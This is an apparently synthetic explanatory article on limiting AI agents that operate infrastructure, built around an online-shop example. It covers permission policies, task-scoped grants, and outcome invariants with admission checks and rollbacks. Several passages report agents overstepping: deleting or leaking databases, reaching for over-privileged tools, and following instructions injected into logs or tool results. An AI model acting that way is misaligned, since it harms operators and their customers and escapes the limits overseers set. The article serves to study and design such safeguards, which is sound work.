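# Permission-based and outcome-based bounds on AI agents that operate infrastructure

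## What does it mean to bound an AI agent that runs infrastructure?

An infrastructure agent is an AI system that issues commands to change live servers, networks, databases or cloud services. Most combine a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with software tools that run the commands the model writes. Companies give these agents work that engineers used to do by hand, such as diagnosing slow websites, restarting programs that hang, scaling services (adding or removing computing capacity), patching software, migrating data to new storage and deleting unused resources. The operator is the person or team responsible for the system the agent works on. Bounding an agent means limiting what it can do to that system through a mechanism outside the agent, so that the limit holds even when the agent's reasoning is wrong.

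The large cloud companies now sell these agents as ordinary products. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had made its DevOps Agent generally available by April 2026. AWS markets it for resolving and preventing incidents on its own cloud, other companies' clouds and customers' own machines. Microsoft's equivalent is Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running). It can run almost any command in Azure's command-line tool, and the main exceptions are deletions and commands on the store of passwords and keys.

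An operator can bound an AI agent that runs infrastructure in two ways. Permission-based bounds limit which commands the agent may issue and what it may issue them on. Outcome-based bounds limit the condition in which the agent may leave the system, whatever commands it used.

### How a command reaches a live system

Many online services run on Kubernetes, open-source software that spreads programs across a group of machines. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* defines a cluster as a control plane and a set of worker machines, called nodes, that run the applications. The control plane is the software that assigns programs to nodes and replaces what fails. A busy service usually runs as several replicas, which are identical running copies of one program that share the incoming requests. A namespace is a named section of the cluster that lets one team keep its services separate from another's.

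System state is which programs are running at a given moment, in how many replicas, with which settings and on what data. For almost every object in a cluster, Kubernetes holds a desired state, such as "three replicas", and a current state, which describes what is actually running. If one of the three replicas fails, the control plane detects the difference and starts a replacement. This protects a service well against broken hardware but not against a wrong instruction. If an agent changes the desired number from three to one, the control plane removes two healthy replicas to match.

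*Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways agents can issue such instructions: web pages with buttons, typed commands, code libraries, and files that describe the system an operator wants, from which a tool works out the necessary changes. All of these end in calls to an API (application programming interface), the fixed set of requests that one piece of software accepts from another. In a Kubernetes cluster, the calls go to the API server, and the command-line tool kubectl turns typed commands into those calls.

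That convergence makes an agent easier to bound, since most changes pass through the same point. But Li and colleagues point out that a provider sees individual calls on shared resources and lacks the context that would connect them to what the caller was trying to do. A request to delete a disk looks the same whether it is part of a careful clean-up or the result of a misunderstanding.

The API checks the caller's credential, a key or token that proves who is calling, and the caller's role, a named bundle of permissions. Microsoft starts its agent with a role that can only read. If the operator grants it the Contributor role on a group of resources, the agent can manage everything in that group. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling agents in companies, explains that when an agent holds credentials for operations that change a live system, such as taking a node out of service or redirecting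 traffic, the agent's reasoning determines which changes reach that system.

### Why a wrong command needs no attacker

Security engineers built credentials and roles chiefly to keep the wrong people out. An operator gives an infrastructure agent access on purpose, so the agent's mistaken requests carry valid credentials. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) summarizes the problem as "authorized actions are not necessarily safe actions". In one of its examples, an agent deletes a database that looks unused, although another program still depends on it. An ordinary API allows the deletion because the request has the right form and the agent has the right role, and it does not check whether other programs depend on the database.

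Two agents can also do harm together while each follows its instructions. Li and colleagues describe one agent told to destroy a virtual machine permanently and another told to replace the same machine by destroying and recreating it. If the second agent's destroy command goes through first, the first agent gets an error, keeps retrying, and eventually destroys the replacement. A single agent can also lose track of its own work. *KedgeFlow* covers the case where a reply from the cloud never arrives, so the agent can't tell whether its command took effect or whether to send it again.

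These constructed cases show how damage can happen, not how often it does. Damage of this general kind does occur, though. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, refers to dozens of accounts of agents that, while trying to finish a task, leaked customer data, took important databases offline or deleted them.

Attackers can also cause an agent to issue harmful commands. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a log file or support ticket, and the agent reads and acts on them. A limit outside the agent applies to a harmful command whether it came from planted instructions or the agent's own faulty reasoning, so the operator has less need to tell the two apart.

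### Permission bounds and outcome bounds

A permission bound limits which actions an agent may take on which resources. For example, a role might allow an agent to restart one web application and do nothing else. Most advice on permissions rests on the principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the permissions that the job needs.

An outcome bound limits which states of the system an agent may bring about, whatever actions it uses. The same homeowner might say that the house must never fall below 12 degrees in winter, so that the pipes don't freeze, and let the sitter choose whether to use the boiler, the stove or an electric heater. A technical example is the rule that no store of customer files may ever be open to the public. Such a rule is an invariant, a statement about the system's state that must stay true. Software can enforce it by testing a proposed change before carrying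 it out (an admission check), or by returning the system to a recorded earlier state after a change that breaks the rule (a rollback).

Human approval is separate from both kinds of bound, and operators can add it to either. In Microsoft's design, permissions determine whether the agent can reach a resource, and the "run mode" determines whether it must ask first. Approval lets a person decide cases that would otherwise need a written rule. It also makes the agent wait, and Wheatley reports that many users think this defeats the purpose of automating the work.

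Vendors are trying to avoid the wait by using stricter rules. On 1 December 2026 AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical logic to prove that an agent will stay within the rules its owner has set. The operator still has to choose those rules and decide whether they should describe actions or states.

### A worked example: the online shop

Suppose an online shop runs on one Kubernetes cluster. Its checkout service has 12 replicas, each able to serve 100 requests a second, so the service can handle 1,200 requests a second, and its peak load is 800.

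The checkout uses a database of orders. One instance of the database, the primary, accepts changes. Two copies repeat every change shortly afterwards and can take over if the primary fails. A nightly job also writes a separate backup, from which the operator can restore the database. The copies can't replace the backup, because if an agent deletes the table of orders on the primary, both copies repeat the deletion and only the backup still contains the orders.

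The operator asks an agent to cut the compute bill, which is what the shop pays for its machines. Later the operator asks the same agent to fix slow checkouts.

One possible permission bound for this agent is short: it may read everything, scale services in the shop's namespace, and delete nothing. An outcome bound for the same agent could consist of four invariants:

- The checkout's capacity is at least 1.25 times its current load.
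- A backup exists that is under 24 hours old and that the operator can restore.
- The database's primary and at least one copy are running.
- The error rate, the share of requests that fail, is under 1%.

In the first task, the capacity rule requires enough replicas at peak load to handle 1.25 × 800 = 1,000 requests a second, which is 10 replicas. The agent can therefore remove two of the 12 and save a sixth of the checkout's compute. If the load falls to 200 at night, the rule requires capacity for 250, and three replicas are enough, provided the agent adds the others back before morning. The permission bound has no capacity requirement, so the agent may cut the checkout to four replicas at the busiest hour, enough for only half the requests, using only commands the operator has allowed.

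The invariants also have gaps. None of the four covers the shop's archive of old invoices, so an agent trying to save money could delete the archive without violating any of them. The rule "delete nothing" prevents this, but only for the agent's own commands. When the agent scales the checkout from 12 replicas to 10, it sends no delete command, but the control plane deletes two replicas in response. An agent's authority is everything it can cause to happen, including through other programs, so it can extend beyond what the agent has direct permission to do.

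### Open-ended operations work

The second task is harder to bound because "slow checkouts" is a symptom. The cause may be too few replicas, a faulty new release, a bad setting, a failing node, an overloaded database or a problem at the payment company. Operations work is open-ended when the operator must write the bound before knowing the fault, the remedy or the resources involved.

Much incident work fits that description. Microsoft's reason for using an agent instead of a fixed script is that the same symptom may call for a restart in one case and more capacity in another. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test of operations agents on live clusters, bases its mix of injected faults on an earlier study of production incidents at a large cloud service. Code bugs account for 27.0% of the mix, failures in services the program depends on for 16.4%, infrastructure for 15.8%,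 deployment for 13.2%, configuration bugs for 12.5%, databases or networks for 10.5% and authentication for 4.6%. An operator who wrote permissions only for code bugs, the most common cause, would be prepared for about a quarter of these faults.

There are far more specific faults than categories of fault. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), another live test, starts with 47 basic faults and 139 services that can suffer them. These give 3,623 sensible pairs, not counting incidents that combine two faults. The operator's problem is smaller than that figure suggests, because restarting, scaling, undoing a release and correcting a setting each deal with many faults. The agents in *SRE-Marathon* work with a fairly short list of such repairs. But the list includes changing a service's source code, and permission to do that allows an enormous range of results.

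Suppose yesterday's release slowed the shop's checkouts. The right repair is to roll back to the previous release, but the permission bound does not allow it. The agent can add replicas, which raises the bill without fixing the fault, or hand the problem to the operator. If only the four invariants bound the agent, it could roll back the release at once. It could also try many other changes that nobody foresaw, as long as the invariants held.

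Plenty of operations work is predictable. An operator can list in advance nearly everything that a daily health check or a cost report involves, and Microsoft recommends that its agent do both without asking. Incidents in production, the live systems that customers use, are more open-ended, and for those Microsoft recommends that a person approve each change.

### Coverage, brittleness and operator burden

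Three measures can be used to compare the bounds. The first is coverage, the share of harmful changes that a bound stops. The shop's permission bound stops the agent from deleting the invoices but not from leaving the checkout with too little capacity, and the invariants do the reverse. A coverage figure therefore means little without a list of the harms counted.

Brittleness is how easily a bound fails when the system or task changes after the operator writes the bound. It can fail by allowing harm or by blocking work the shop needs. If the shop moves its checkout to a new namespace, the permission to scale no longer covers it. If a new release halves the number of requests each replica can serve, a capacity rule that still assumes 100 a second will allow replica cuts that overload the service.

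Operator burden is the work that a bound creates for people. It includes writing and updating the rules, answering approval requests, investigating false alarms, and doing by hand whatever the bound prevents the agent from doing. Some of this work comes before the agent ever acts alone. For example, Microsoft advises operators to watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then to let it act without approval only in the kinds of cases where they have consistently approved its recommendations.

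## How do permission bounds work, and how narrow can they be made?

The principle of least privilege dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* applied it to every program and every user of a computer system. *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005) quotes the passage, which says the main reason for the principle is that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". That reason fits infrastructure agents well, since they use valid credentials even when they make mistakes.

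Companies have mostly applied the principle to roles rather than individual tasks. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) attributes this to the time people would spend changing an employee's permissions for every task. Companies instead give each role every permission it might need. An agent's task arrives as text, so software could in principle read it and work out a narrower set of permissions.

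### One request, step by step

Suppose the shop rents its machines from AWS and the agent, looking into slow checkouts, asks AWS for the order database's performance figures. A policy is a document that lists which actions a caller may or may not take on which resources. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* gives the outline of how policies settle such a request, and AWS (2025) gives the detail in draft documentation for its European cloud:

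1. AWS checks the agent's credential, which establishes its identity and the role it is acting in.
2. AWS collects the details of the request and works out which policies apply.
3. AWS searches all of those policies for an explicit deny, a statement that forbids the request. A single one ends in refusal, whatever the other policies allow.
4. If the company has set policies for all its accounts, those must allow the request.
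5. A policy on the role, or on the database itself, must allow the request. If none does, AWS refuses, because refusal is the default.
6. If the operator has given the role a permissions boundary, which is AWS's name for an upper limit on a role, the boundary must allow the request too.
7. A temporary credential can carry a further policy of its own, and that must also allow the request.
8. If every check passes, AWS returns the figures.

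A permissions boundary grants nothing by itself. If the role's policy allows restarting and deleting, and the boundary allows reading and restarting, the agent can only restart. One team can therefore write an agent's role while another limits what that role can do.

However, AWS allows an action that the boundary and the temporary credential's policy both leave out if a policy on the resource grants access directly to the role's current session. An explicit deny still blocks the request. An operator who wants to prevent all deletion should therefore deny it explicitly rather than just leave it off the list of allowed actions.

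None of the eight steps checks how a request would affect the shop, such as whether the remaining machines could handle the load if the agent shut one down.

### Narrowing below the role

Roles and tokens often grant far more access than a job needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, where programmers store code in projects called repositories. One common type of access token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. But the agent needs only two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository.

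An operator can start by limiting which tools the agent sees. Hiding the delete tool helps only if the agent has no other way to delete, such as a general command line. Checking each call as the agent makes it is stricter. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for authorizing actions at this point, because a valid credential shows who is calling but not whether the action belongs to the task.

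The check can also cover a call's arguments, which are the values the agent fills in, such as which service to scale and to how many replicas. *Progent* (2025) presents a control layer that makes such checks between an agent and its tools. Its rules allow or forbid a tool by name and can set conditions on the arguments. For the shop, one rule could allow the scaling tool only when the namespace is the shop's own and the number of replicas is between 3 and 20. When a call breaks the rules, Progent blocks it and carries out the fallback the rule specifies.

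People can write Progent's rules by hand, or a language model can draft them. The model reads the user's request, picks out the relevant tools and restricts their arguments. After a tool returns a result, the model checks whether the restrictions need to change. Updating the rules this way suits operations work, where the first log may reveal which service is at fault. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which reviews Progent, warns that instructions an attacker plants in a tool's result could cause the update to loosen the rules. Parkinson and colleagues describe Progent as widening a policy only with approval, which would prevent this but make the agent wait for an answer.

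Limiting which calls an agent can make does not fully control what data it receives. A permitted log search may return customers' addresses, and withdrawing the permission afterwards does not remove the addresses from the text the agent is working with. Splitting a broad read permission into several by data sensitivity reduces this problem.

Agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of a job. Surapani and colleagues hold that in a well-designed system, authority only shrinks as it passes from agent to sub-agent. This may fail if a sub-agent has separate credentials, because an agent that cannot delete anything could ask a sub-agent with delete permission to do it.

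### Permissions for a single task

A task-scoped grant gives an agent the permissions for one job and withdraws them when the job ends. The hard part is predicting which permissions the job will need.

Noyan tested a design that grants a permission only if three checks agree. The first is a role ceiling, a fixed list of the permissions an agent in a given department may ever hold. The second is a classifier, a small language model trained to predict which permissions a task needs. The third is a list of forbidden combinations. For example, an agent that can both read a database and send web requests could leak the data, so the rule removes its permission to send web requests unless it belongs to the data department.

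The data were 600 invented office tasks at a company with six departments, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counted for 3, 2 or 1 points according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 carried 31 points of exposure. The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of that, which left about 22 points. The ceiling and the classifier together removed 84.4% and left about 5.

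This measure favors strict systems because it also credits them for removing permissions that the task needed. An agent with no permissions would score 100%. The error rates are more informative. At its standard settings, the classifier granted at least one unnecessary permission on 23% of tasks and withheld at least one required permission on 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples, granted unnecessary permissions on 42% of tasks and withheld required ones on 11%.

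Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they need, and precision, the share of granted permissions that were correct, should average at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. The closest one used a fixed list of rules for one troublesome permission, sending email outside the company. Its precision was 0.94, but 18% of tasks lacked a permission they needed.

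The forbidden combinations removed nothing further while the classifier was working. When Noyan bypassed the classifier, the combinations cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never used both halves of a forbidden pair. Checking only when the agent tries to use the second half of a forbidden pair should avoid most of these blocks, but Noyan did not test this.

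The 600 tasks included no attacks, so the results don't measure how often an attacker could obtain extra permissions by altering the task description. Open-ended operations work is also difficult for a classifier that reads only the task description, because "fix slow checkouts" gives little indication of which repair the agent will need.

An exactly worded task can limit an agent much more narrowly than a list of permissions can. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe PAuth, a system they built for agents that use online services such as banks. They object that ordinary permissions cover a type of action, such as "transfer", without limiting the amount or the recipient. A user who wants to send $100 to one person has to let the agent transfer any sum to anyone.

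In their main example, a user tells an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the text of the task so that the agent cannot alter it, and PAuth then works as follows:

1. Chase's server uses a language model to translate the task into a short program in a restricted language.
2. A fixed algorithm extracts from that program the one call that Chase should expect, which is a transfer to Citi of a quarter of whatever balance Citi reports, provided the balance is over $1,000.
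3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record, which the agent cannot forge.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the record. Chase checks the signature and the condition, divides 1,200 by 4, and accepts the request.

A request for $301, or for a payment to someone else, does not match. Chase then asks the user whether to allow it.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them, for instance by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. It accepted only 71 of the tasks in their original wording. The other 29 left out a value or pointed to one stored elsewhere. One, for example, asked the agent to "update my rent payment" without giving the new rent. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, PAuth accepted all 100.

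The design also relies on users to check each task's text carefully before signing it, and it lets every server involved see the text. Those are reasonable conditions for a bank payment. For the shop, PAuth would work well for "scale the checkout to 10 replicas" but probably not for "fix slow checkouts", because nobody can write the program for a repair before finding the fault. The system would remain safe, but the operator would have to approve the repairs one by one.

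### Charging an agent for its authority

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, a scheme in which an agent's permissions grow and shrink during a job. The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. It can request more, up to a limit called the envelope, which stays fixed unless the agent's owner changes the policy. A ceiling rules out certain actions and combinations altogether.

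The agent gets every permission above the baseline on a temporary lease. Stronger permissions have higher weights (read 1, write 3, administer 9) and shorter leases. With the paper's suggested values, the longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so the agent can hold a read permission for up to an hour, a write permission for up to 20 minutes and an administrative permission for less than 7 minutes.

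Leases also cost units from a budget, which refills slowly. The agent sees the price before it chooses:

cost per minute = 1 / (1 − proximity) × the sum of (weight × repeat factor) over all leased permissions

The repeat factor is 1 for a first request. It rises when the agent has made other requests recently, and the rise fades with time. Proximity is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent's session already contains. The main forbidden combination has three elements: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. With one element present, proximity is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5; with two, they are 2/3 and 3. A third would make the multiplier infinite, and the system refuses that request without checking the budget.

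Suppose the shop's agent can read the logs as part of its baseline. Logs count as untrusted input because outsiders can get text into them. Leasing read access to the checkout's settings then uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a second element, which raises the multiplier to 3 for both permissions, so together they use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that leases both for 20 minutes uses 240 units. If it instead reads for 10 minutes to find the fault, then adds write access for 5 minutes and returns both, it uses 15 + 60 = 75 units, not counting a small surcharge for the second request.

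The combination rule tightly restricts infrastructure agents. An agent that reads logs and changes live settings already has two of the three elements, so it cannot read customers' orders in the same session, even if a damaged order is slowing the checkout. Giving up write access does not help, because the system counts every element the session has ever contained. It counts them all because the agent keeps what it has read after the permission is gone. The owner would have to approve an exception.

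The budget sets a firm limit if all of the agent's access runs through the system. In the paper's example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. An agent that starts with a full budget can use at most 900 units in an hour, enough to hold five write permissions for the whole hour at the lowest rate. But an agent can delete a database in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this, and advise owners either to forbid irreversible actions through the ceiling or to require approval for each use.

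The scheme is a proposal that has not been evaluated beyond a short simulation, and its weights and budgets are illustrative. Its leases and ceiling would constrain the agent whatever it did, but the saving in the shop example depends on the agent preferring the plan that uses less of the budget.

### Agents reach for stronger tools than they need

Many models do not prefer less powerful tools when using more powerful ones carries no penalty. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. The ordinary tools at first returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. Six of the 11 models chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of the scenarios before trying all the ordinary ones.

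Qwen3-8B, a small open model, over-reached in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates, with DeepSeek-v3.2 over-reaching in 46.4% of them. Companies have released newer models since these tests.

Errors made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose a powerful tool. It chose one at the outset in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. This matters for operations because tools are likely to time out or fail while an agent is handling an incident.

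Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, used the same scenarios to test one part of the elastic idea, showing the model a cost score for each tool. They added a label such as "write, cost 3/10" to each tool's description but enforced nothing. On Qwen3.5-397B, the labels cut the share of scenarios in which the model chose a powerful tool too early from 38.4% to 19.1%. The share in which it used one at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. In one typical run, the model tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful one, although retrying any ordinary tool would have worked.

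Labels had more effect when the researchers combined them with an instruction to use the least privilege and to retry at the same privilege level first. The same model then used powerful tools in 39.3% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was safe but too quick to give up to be much use. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, so without labels or instructions it finished only about a fifth of the tasks.

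Even with the best combination, most of the models still used powerful tools in a sizeable share of scenarios. An operator who can't accept a particular action has to withhold permission for it.

### There may be no single smallest grant

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, shows that a task can have several least sets of permissions, although advice to grant the least set assumes there is only one. Xu compares grants by the operations they allow, so grant F is smaller than grant G if G allows everything F allows and more. Two grants can allow different operations and each be enough for a task, even though no smaller grant within either would be enough.

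Google's published permissions contain a clear case. To read basic information about a project in BigQuery, its service for analyzing large datasets, an agent can use either of two grants:

| | "bigquery" | "cloud-platform.read-only" |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |

The second grant gives access to more than the first but allows fewer changes. By Xu's count, which relies largely on the type of web request each operation uses, the second still allows some changes despite its name. Which grant is smaller depends on a judgment about which risk matters more.

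Xu found no unique smallest grant for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services, and for 3.2% on Google's services. Xu built these tasks from the companies' permission tables, so the rates may not match what agents encounter in practice. Simple privilege scores can fail to distinguish between sufficient grants. For one Microsoft task, two sufficient grants have the same privilege level, but one allows 355 operations and the other 11.

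The shop's operator would face this choice if the agent had to find out why the order database was slow. Full control of only the database would put the orders at risk of damage. Read-only access to every service would keep the orders intact but expose much more customer data.

Leaving the choice of grant to the agent is a poor solution. When Xu offered six leading models a mixture of minimal and larger grants, they chose a minimal one 99.0% of the time. But in 22.1% of their choices, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

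### The shop's permission bound, written out

As a policy, with added limits on replicas and a ban on reading passwords, the shop's permission bound could look like this:

| Rule | Action | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Read settings, logs, data and performance figures | All the shop's systems |
| Allow | Set the number of replicas to between 3 and 20 | Services in the shop's namespace |
| Deny | Read stored passwords and keys | Everywhere |
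| Deny | Delete anything | Everywhere |
| Refuse by default | Any other action | Everywhere |

The operator would issue the permissions as a scoped credential, a key that works only for specified actions and resources and expires after a set time, perhaps an hour.

The agent may read everything except passwords. If it could read the database's administrator password, it could log in with it and do anything the administrator can, including deleting the orders, which is far more than the policy allows.

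The policy still does not let the agent undo a faulty release. The operator could allow the agent to return the checkout to its previous release during the next 30 minutes, but someone would first have to suspect the release.

The limits on replicas are harder to set well because they stay fixed while the load changes. A minimum of three still allows the dangerous cut to four replicas at the busiest hour. A minimum of 10 would prevent that cut but would also rule out the night-time saving.

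## How do outcome bounds work?

Unlike a fixed minimum number of replicas, the shop's capacity invariant adjusts to the load. But software can enforce it only by finding out what state the system is in, or what state a change would lead to. It can do this at three moments:

| Moment | What the software tests | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | A prediction of the resulting state | A model of what each change does |
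| As the change is about to run | The live state | A fresh reading |
| After the change | The measured result, which decides whether the change stays | A faithful undo, one that really restores the earlier state |

Testing a change before making it can prevent harm altogether, but only harm that the model predicts. Measuring afterwards also catches effects that nobody predicted, though users may suffer them until the rollback finishes. An operator can use all three tests on the same change.

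### Before the change: predicting the result

Microsoft was predicting network states years before it sold AI agents. *A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) describes Statesman, which ran in ten datacenters of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A datacenter's network consists of switches, which pass data between servers, and the links between them. Several programs managed these networks independently. For example, one installed new software on switches, and another shut down faulty links.

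Separate programs could each make a sensible decision and together cause a disaster. Suppose two switches connect a group of servers to the rest of the datacenter. One program shuts down a switch because it corrupts data, and another takes the remaining switch offline for an upgrade. Either action alone is safe, but together they cut the servers off.

Statesman did not let the programs change the network directly. A program read the observed state, which described the network as it was, and submitted a proposed state, which described what the program wanted. Statesman then decided whether to add the proposal to the target state, its description of the network it was working to bring about:

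1. It checked that the proposal was possible and did not conflict with changes it had already accepted. A model of dependencies helped here. For instance, nobody can change a switch's settings while the switch is installing new software.
2. It built a map of the network from the observed state and applied both the accepted changes and the new proposal to the map.
3. It tested the invariants on the resulting map.
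4. If they held, it accepted the proposal and sent the commands to the switches. Otherwise it rejected the proposal and gave the reason, so that the program could try something else.

Statesman had two invariants. Every rack of servers needed a path to every other rack in the datacenter and to the outside world, and at least 99% of rack pairs had to keep at least half their normal capacity. Sun and colleagues kept these rules loose enough for ordinary work to continue. A rule that every switch must be running, for example, would block all upgrades.

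In one datacenter, the upgrade program was working through ten groups of four switches. Each rack had a link to each of the four switches in its group, so Statesman let the program upgrade two at a time, which left each rack with half its capacity. Then the repair program shut down a faulty link between one rack and switch 1 of the fourth group, leaving that rack with three links. Statesman still accepted upgrades to switches 1 and 2 together, because the rack had already lost its link to switch 1. But it made the upgrade program, which had no information about the faulty link, upgrade switches 3 and 4 one after the other.

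Statesman tracked about 1.5 million values, such as whether each link was up. One round of checks took 0.5 to 7.6 seconds in most datacenters. In the most complex one, 99% of rounds finished within 11.2 seconds. Reading and writing so many values also took time, so Sun and colleagues advised that programs work on a scale of minutes rather than seconds.

The predictions could not account for anything missing from the map. The rule about paths ignored routing settings, which tell switches where to send data, because operators sometimes use those settings to keep customers apart. A routing mistake that cut off a rack would therefore have passed the check. Networks are also unusually easy to predict, since software can calculate how much capacity remains when a link goes down. The shop has no similar way to calculate whether a new release of its checkout will work.

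A correct prediction can go out of date as the network changes, so Statesman retested its target state in every round. If a change it had already accepted would now break an invariant, it put that change on hold.

### At the moment of change: reading the live state

A system can also make its checks immediately before a command runs. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) does this for repairs to slow services on Kubernetes. A planner, which can be a set of fixed rules or a language model, reads a summary of the fault and proposes one action. Only the executor, a separate piece of ordinary software, has permission to change the cluster.

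The planner can choose from four actions. It can add one replica, raise a service's processor allowance by up to a tenth of a core, roll back a release, or evict one pod. A pod is Kubernetes' unit for running a program, usually one replica, and evicting it from a crowded machine lets a replacement start elsewhere. The executor rejects any other action, and any amount over these limits. It then checks the proposal against the current state of the cluster:

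- If the action adds capacity, the namespace must have enough of its quota left. The quota is the total computing power that the operator lets the namespace use.
- If the action evicts a pod, the service's disruption budget must allow it. This budget is the operator's limit on how many of a service's pods may be out of action at once.
- The number of repairs already in progress must be below a cap.
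- If the operator has set a maintenance window, the current time must fall within it.

All of these depend on fresh readings, since a stale one could let a harmful change through.

Before adding a replica or changing a processor allowance, the executor saves the old settings. After the change, it checks whether the pods are ready to accept requests, and restores the old settings if readiness stays worse for longer than a grace period. It does not monitor evictions or release rollbacks this way.

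Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested ARBITER on a four-machine cluster running a model social network. In ten runs they installed a faulty release, and ARBITER rolled it back every time, in about 80 seconds on average. They compared this with the standard Kubernetes autoscaler, which adds replicas when processors are busy. In five of the runs the fault kept the processors busy, so the autoscaler ran five replicas of the faulty release. In the other five the fault only added a delay, and the autoscaler did nothing.

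ARBITER used fixed rules to make its decisions in those ten runs. When the researchers later gave the same ten fault summaries to three Claude models, the models chose the same rollback all 30 times. In another live test, the front of the site responded slowly to users because of a fault in a service behind it. The fixed rules and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each picked the correct service in five out of five runs, and the autoscaler never did.

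The safety tests mostly concern the limits on actions. Of 78 recorded model answers, ARBITER allowed 77 and refused one that asked for three extra replicas. It also rejected all 11 hostile or broken inputs, which included commands to delete a namespace and to run 99 replicas. It could reject these inputs without checking the cluster's state, so these rejections are evidence for its permission bound.

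An eviction test gives more evidence about the outcome bound. In five runs, ARBITER had to move a pod off an overloaded machine. It waited until a spare replica was ready and the disruption budget allowed a removal, then evicted one pod. All five repairs finished safely, but Habibi and Leon-Garcia do not claim that the repairs made the site faster. Every plan in the live tests also needed approval, which the test software gave automatically to plans that passed validation.

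### After the change: keep it or undo it

STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services, lets its agents try a repair, measures the result, and undoes the repair if it made things worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built it from four agents, which detect faults, diagnose them, repair them and undo failed repairs. They call its outcome bound Transactional No-Regression. It rests on a severity score:

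severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service-level agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

Alerts are automatic warnings. A service-level agreement is a promise to users, for example about how quickly a site responds. The count of unhealthy machines measures lost capacity. The three weights are positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity.

The repair agent groups its commands into a transaction, a set of changes that STRATUS keeps or undoes as a whole:

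1. The agent records the state of the system and its severity.
2. It runs the commands in order.
3. It measures the severity again. If the score is the same or lower, the changes stay, which Chen and colleagues call a commit. If the score is higher or the system has crashed, the agent aborts and the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Their worked examples include these two repairs:

| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Result |
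|---|---|---|
| Move work between machines | 12 → 18 → 9 | Kept |
| Install a release that turns out to be faulty | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undone, so severity returns to 15 |

The first repair makes matters worse before it makes them better. A rule that tested every command separately would have stopped it at 18.

Chen and colleagues prove that an agent following these steps cannot leave the system worse than it was at the start. The result depends on three assumptions:

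- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- The undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- A transaction contains at most K commands. They set K to 20, because the success rate in their tests stopped improving much after about 15 steps.

Severity between transactions never exceeds its starting value, b. The proof is by induction, showing that this is true at the start and that no step can make it false. Severity starts at b. Suppose it is at most b at some later point. If an agent only reads information, the system does not change, so severity stays the same. If a transaction commits, the new severity is no higher than the severity before it. If a transaction aborts, the undo restores the earlier state and its severity. In all three cases, severity remains at or below b. The proof does not depend on the limit of 20 commands, which keeps one transaction from running too long while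 the other agents wait.

The guarantee does not cover what happens during a transaction. Chen and colleagues call the intermediate states "hidden" because the other agents do not see them, but customers do see them. The repair that goes from 15 to 30 begins by cutting a service to zero replicas, so its users have no service until the repair or the undo finishes.

The proof also assumes that only agents change the system. In practice, load rises and machines fail on their own. If traffic jumps during a good repair, the severity score may rise and STRATUS may undo the repair. A harmful change that takes an hour to show its effects can also pass a measurement made right away.

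How much a measurement catches also depends on what it covers. In one test, a service was running the wrong program, and 115 of 117 trial requests failed. Every pod looked healthy, so checking pod health alone would have missed the problem. STRATUS found it because it sends requests as well as checking pods and alerts.

### What a faithful undo requires

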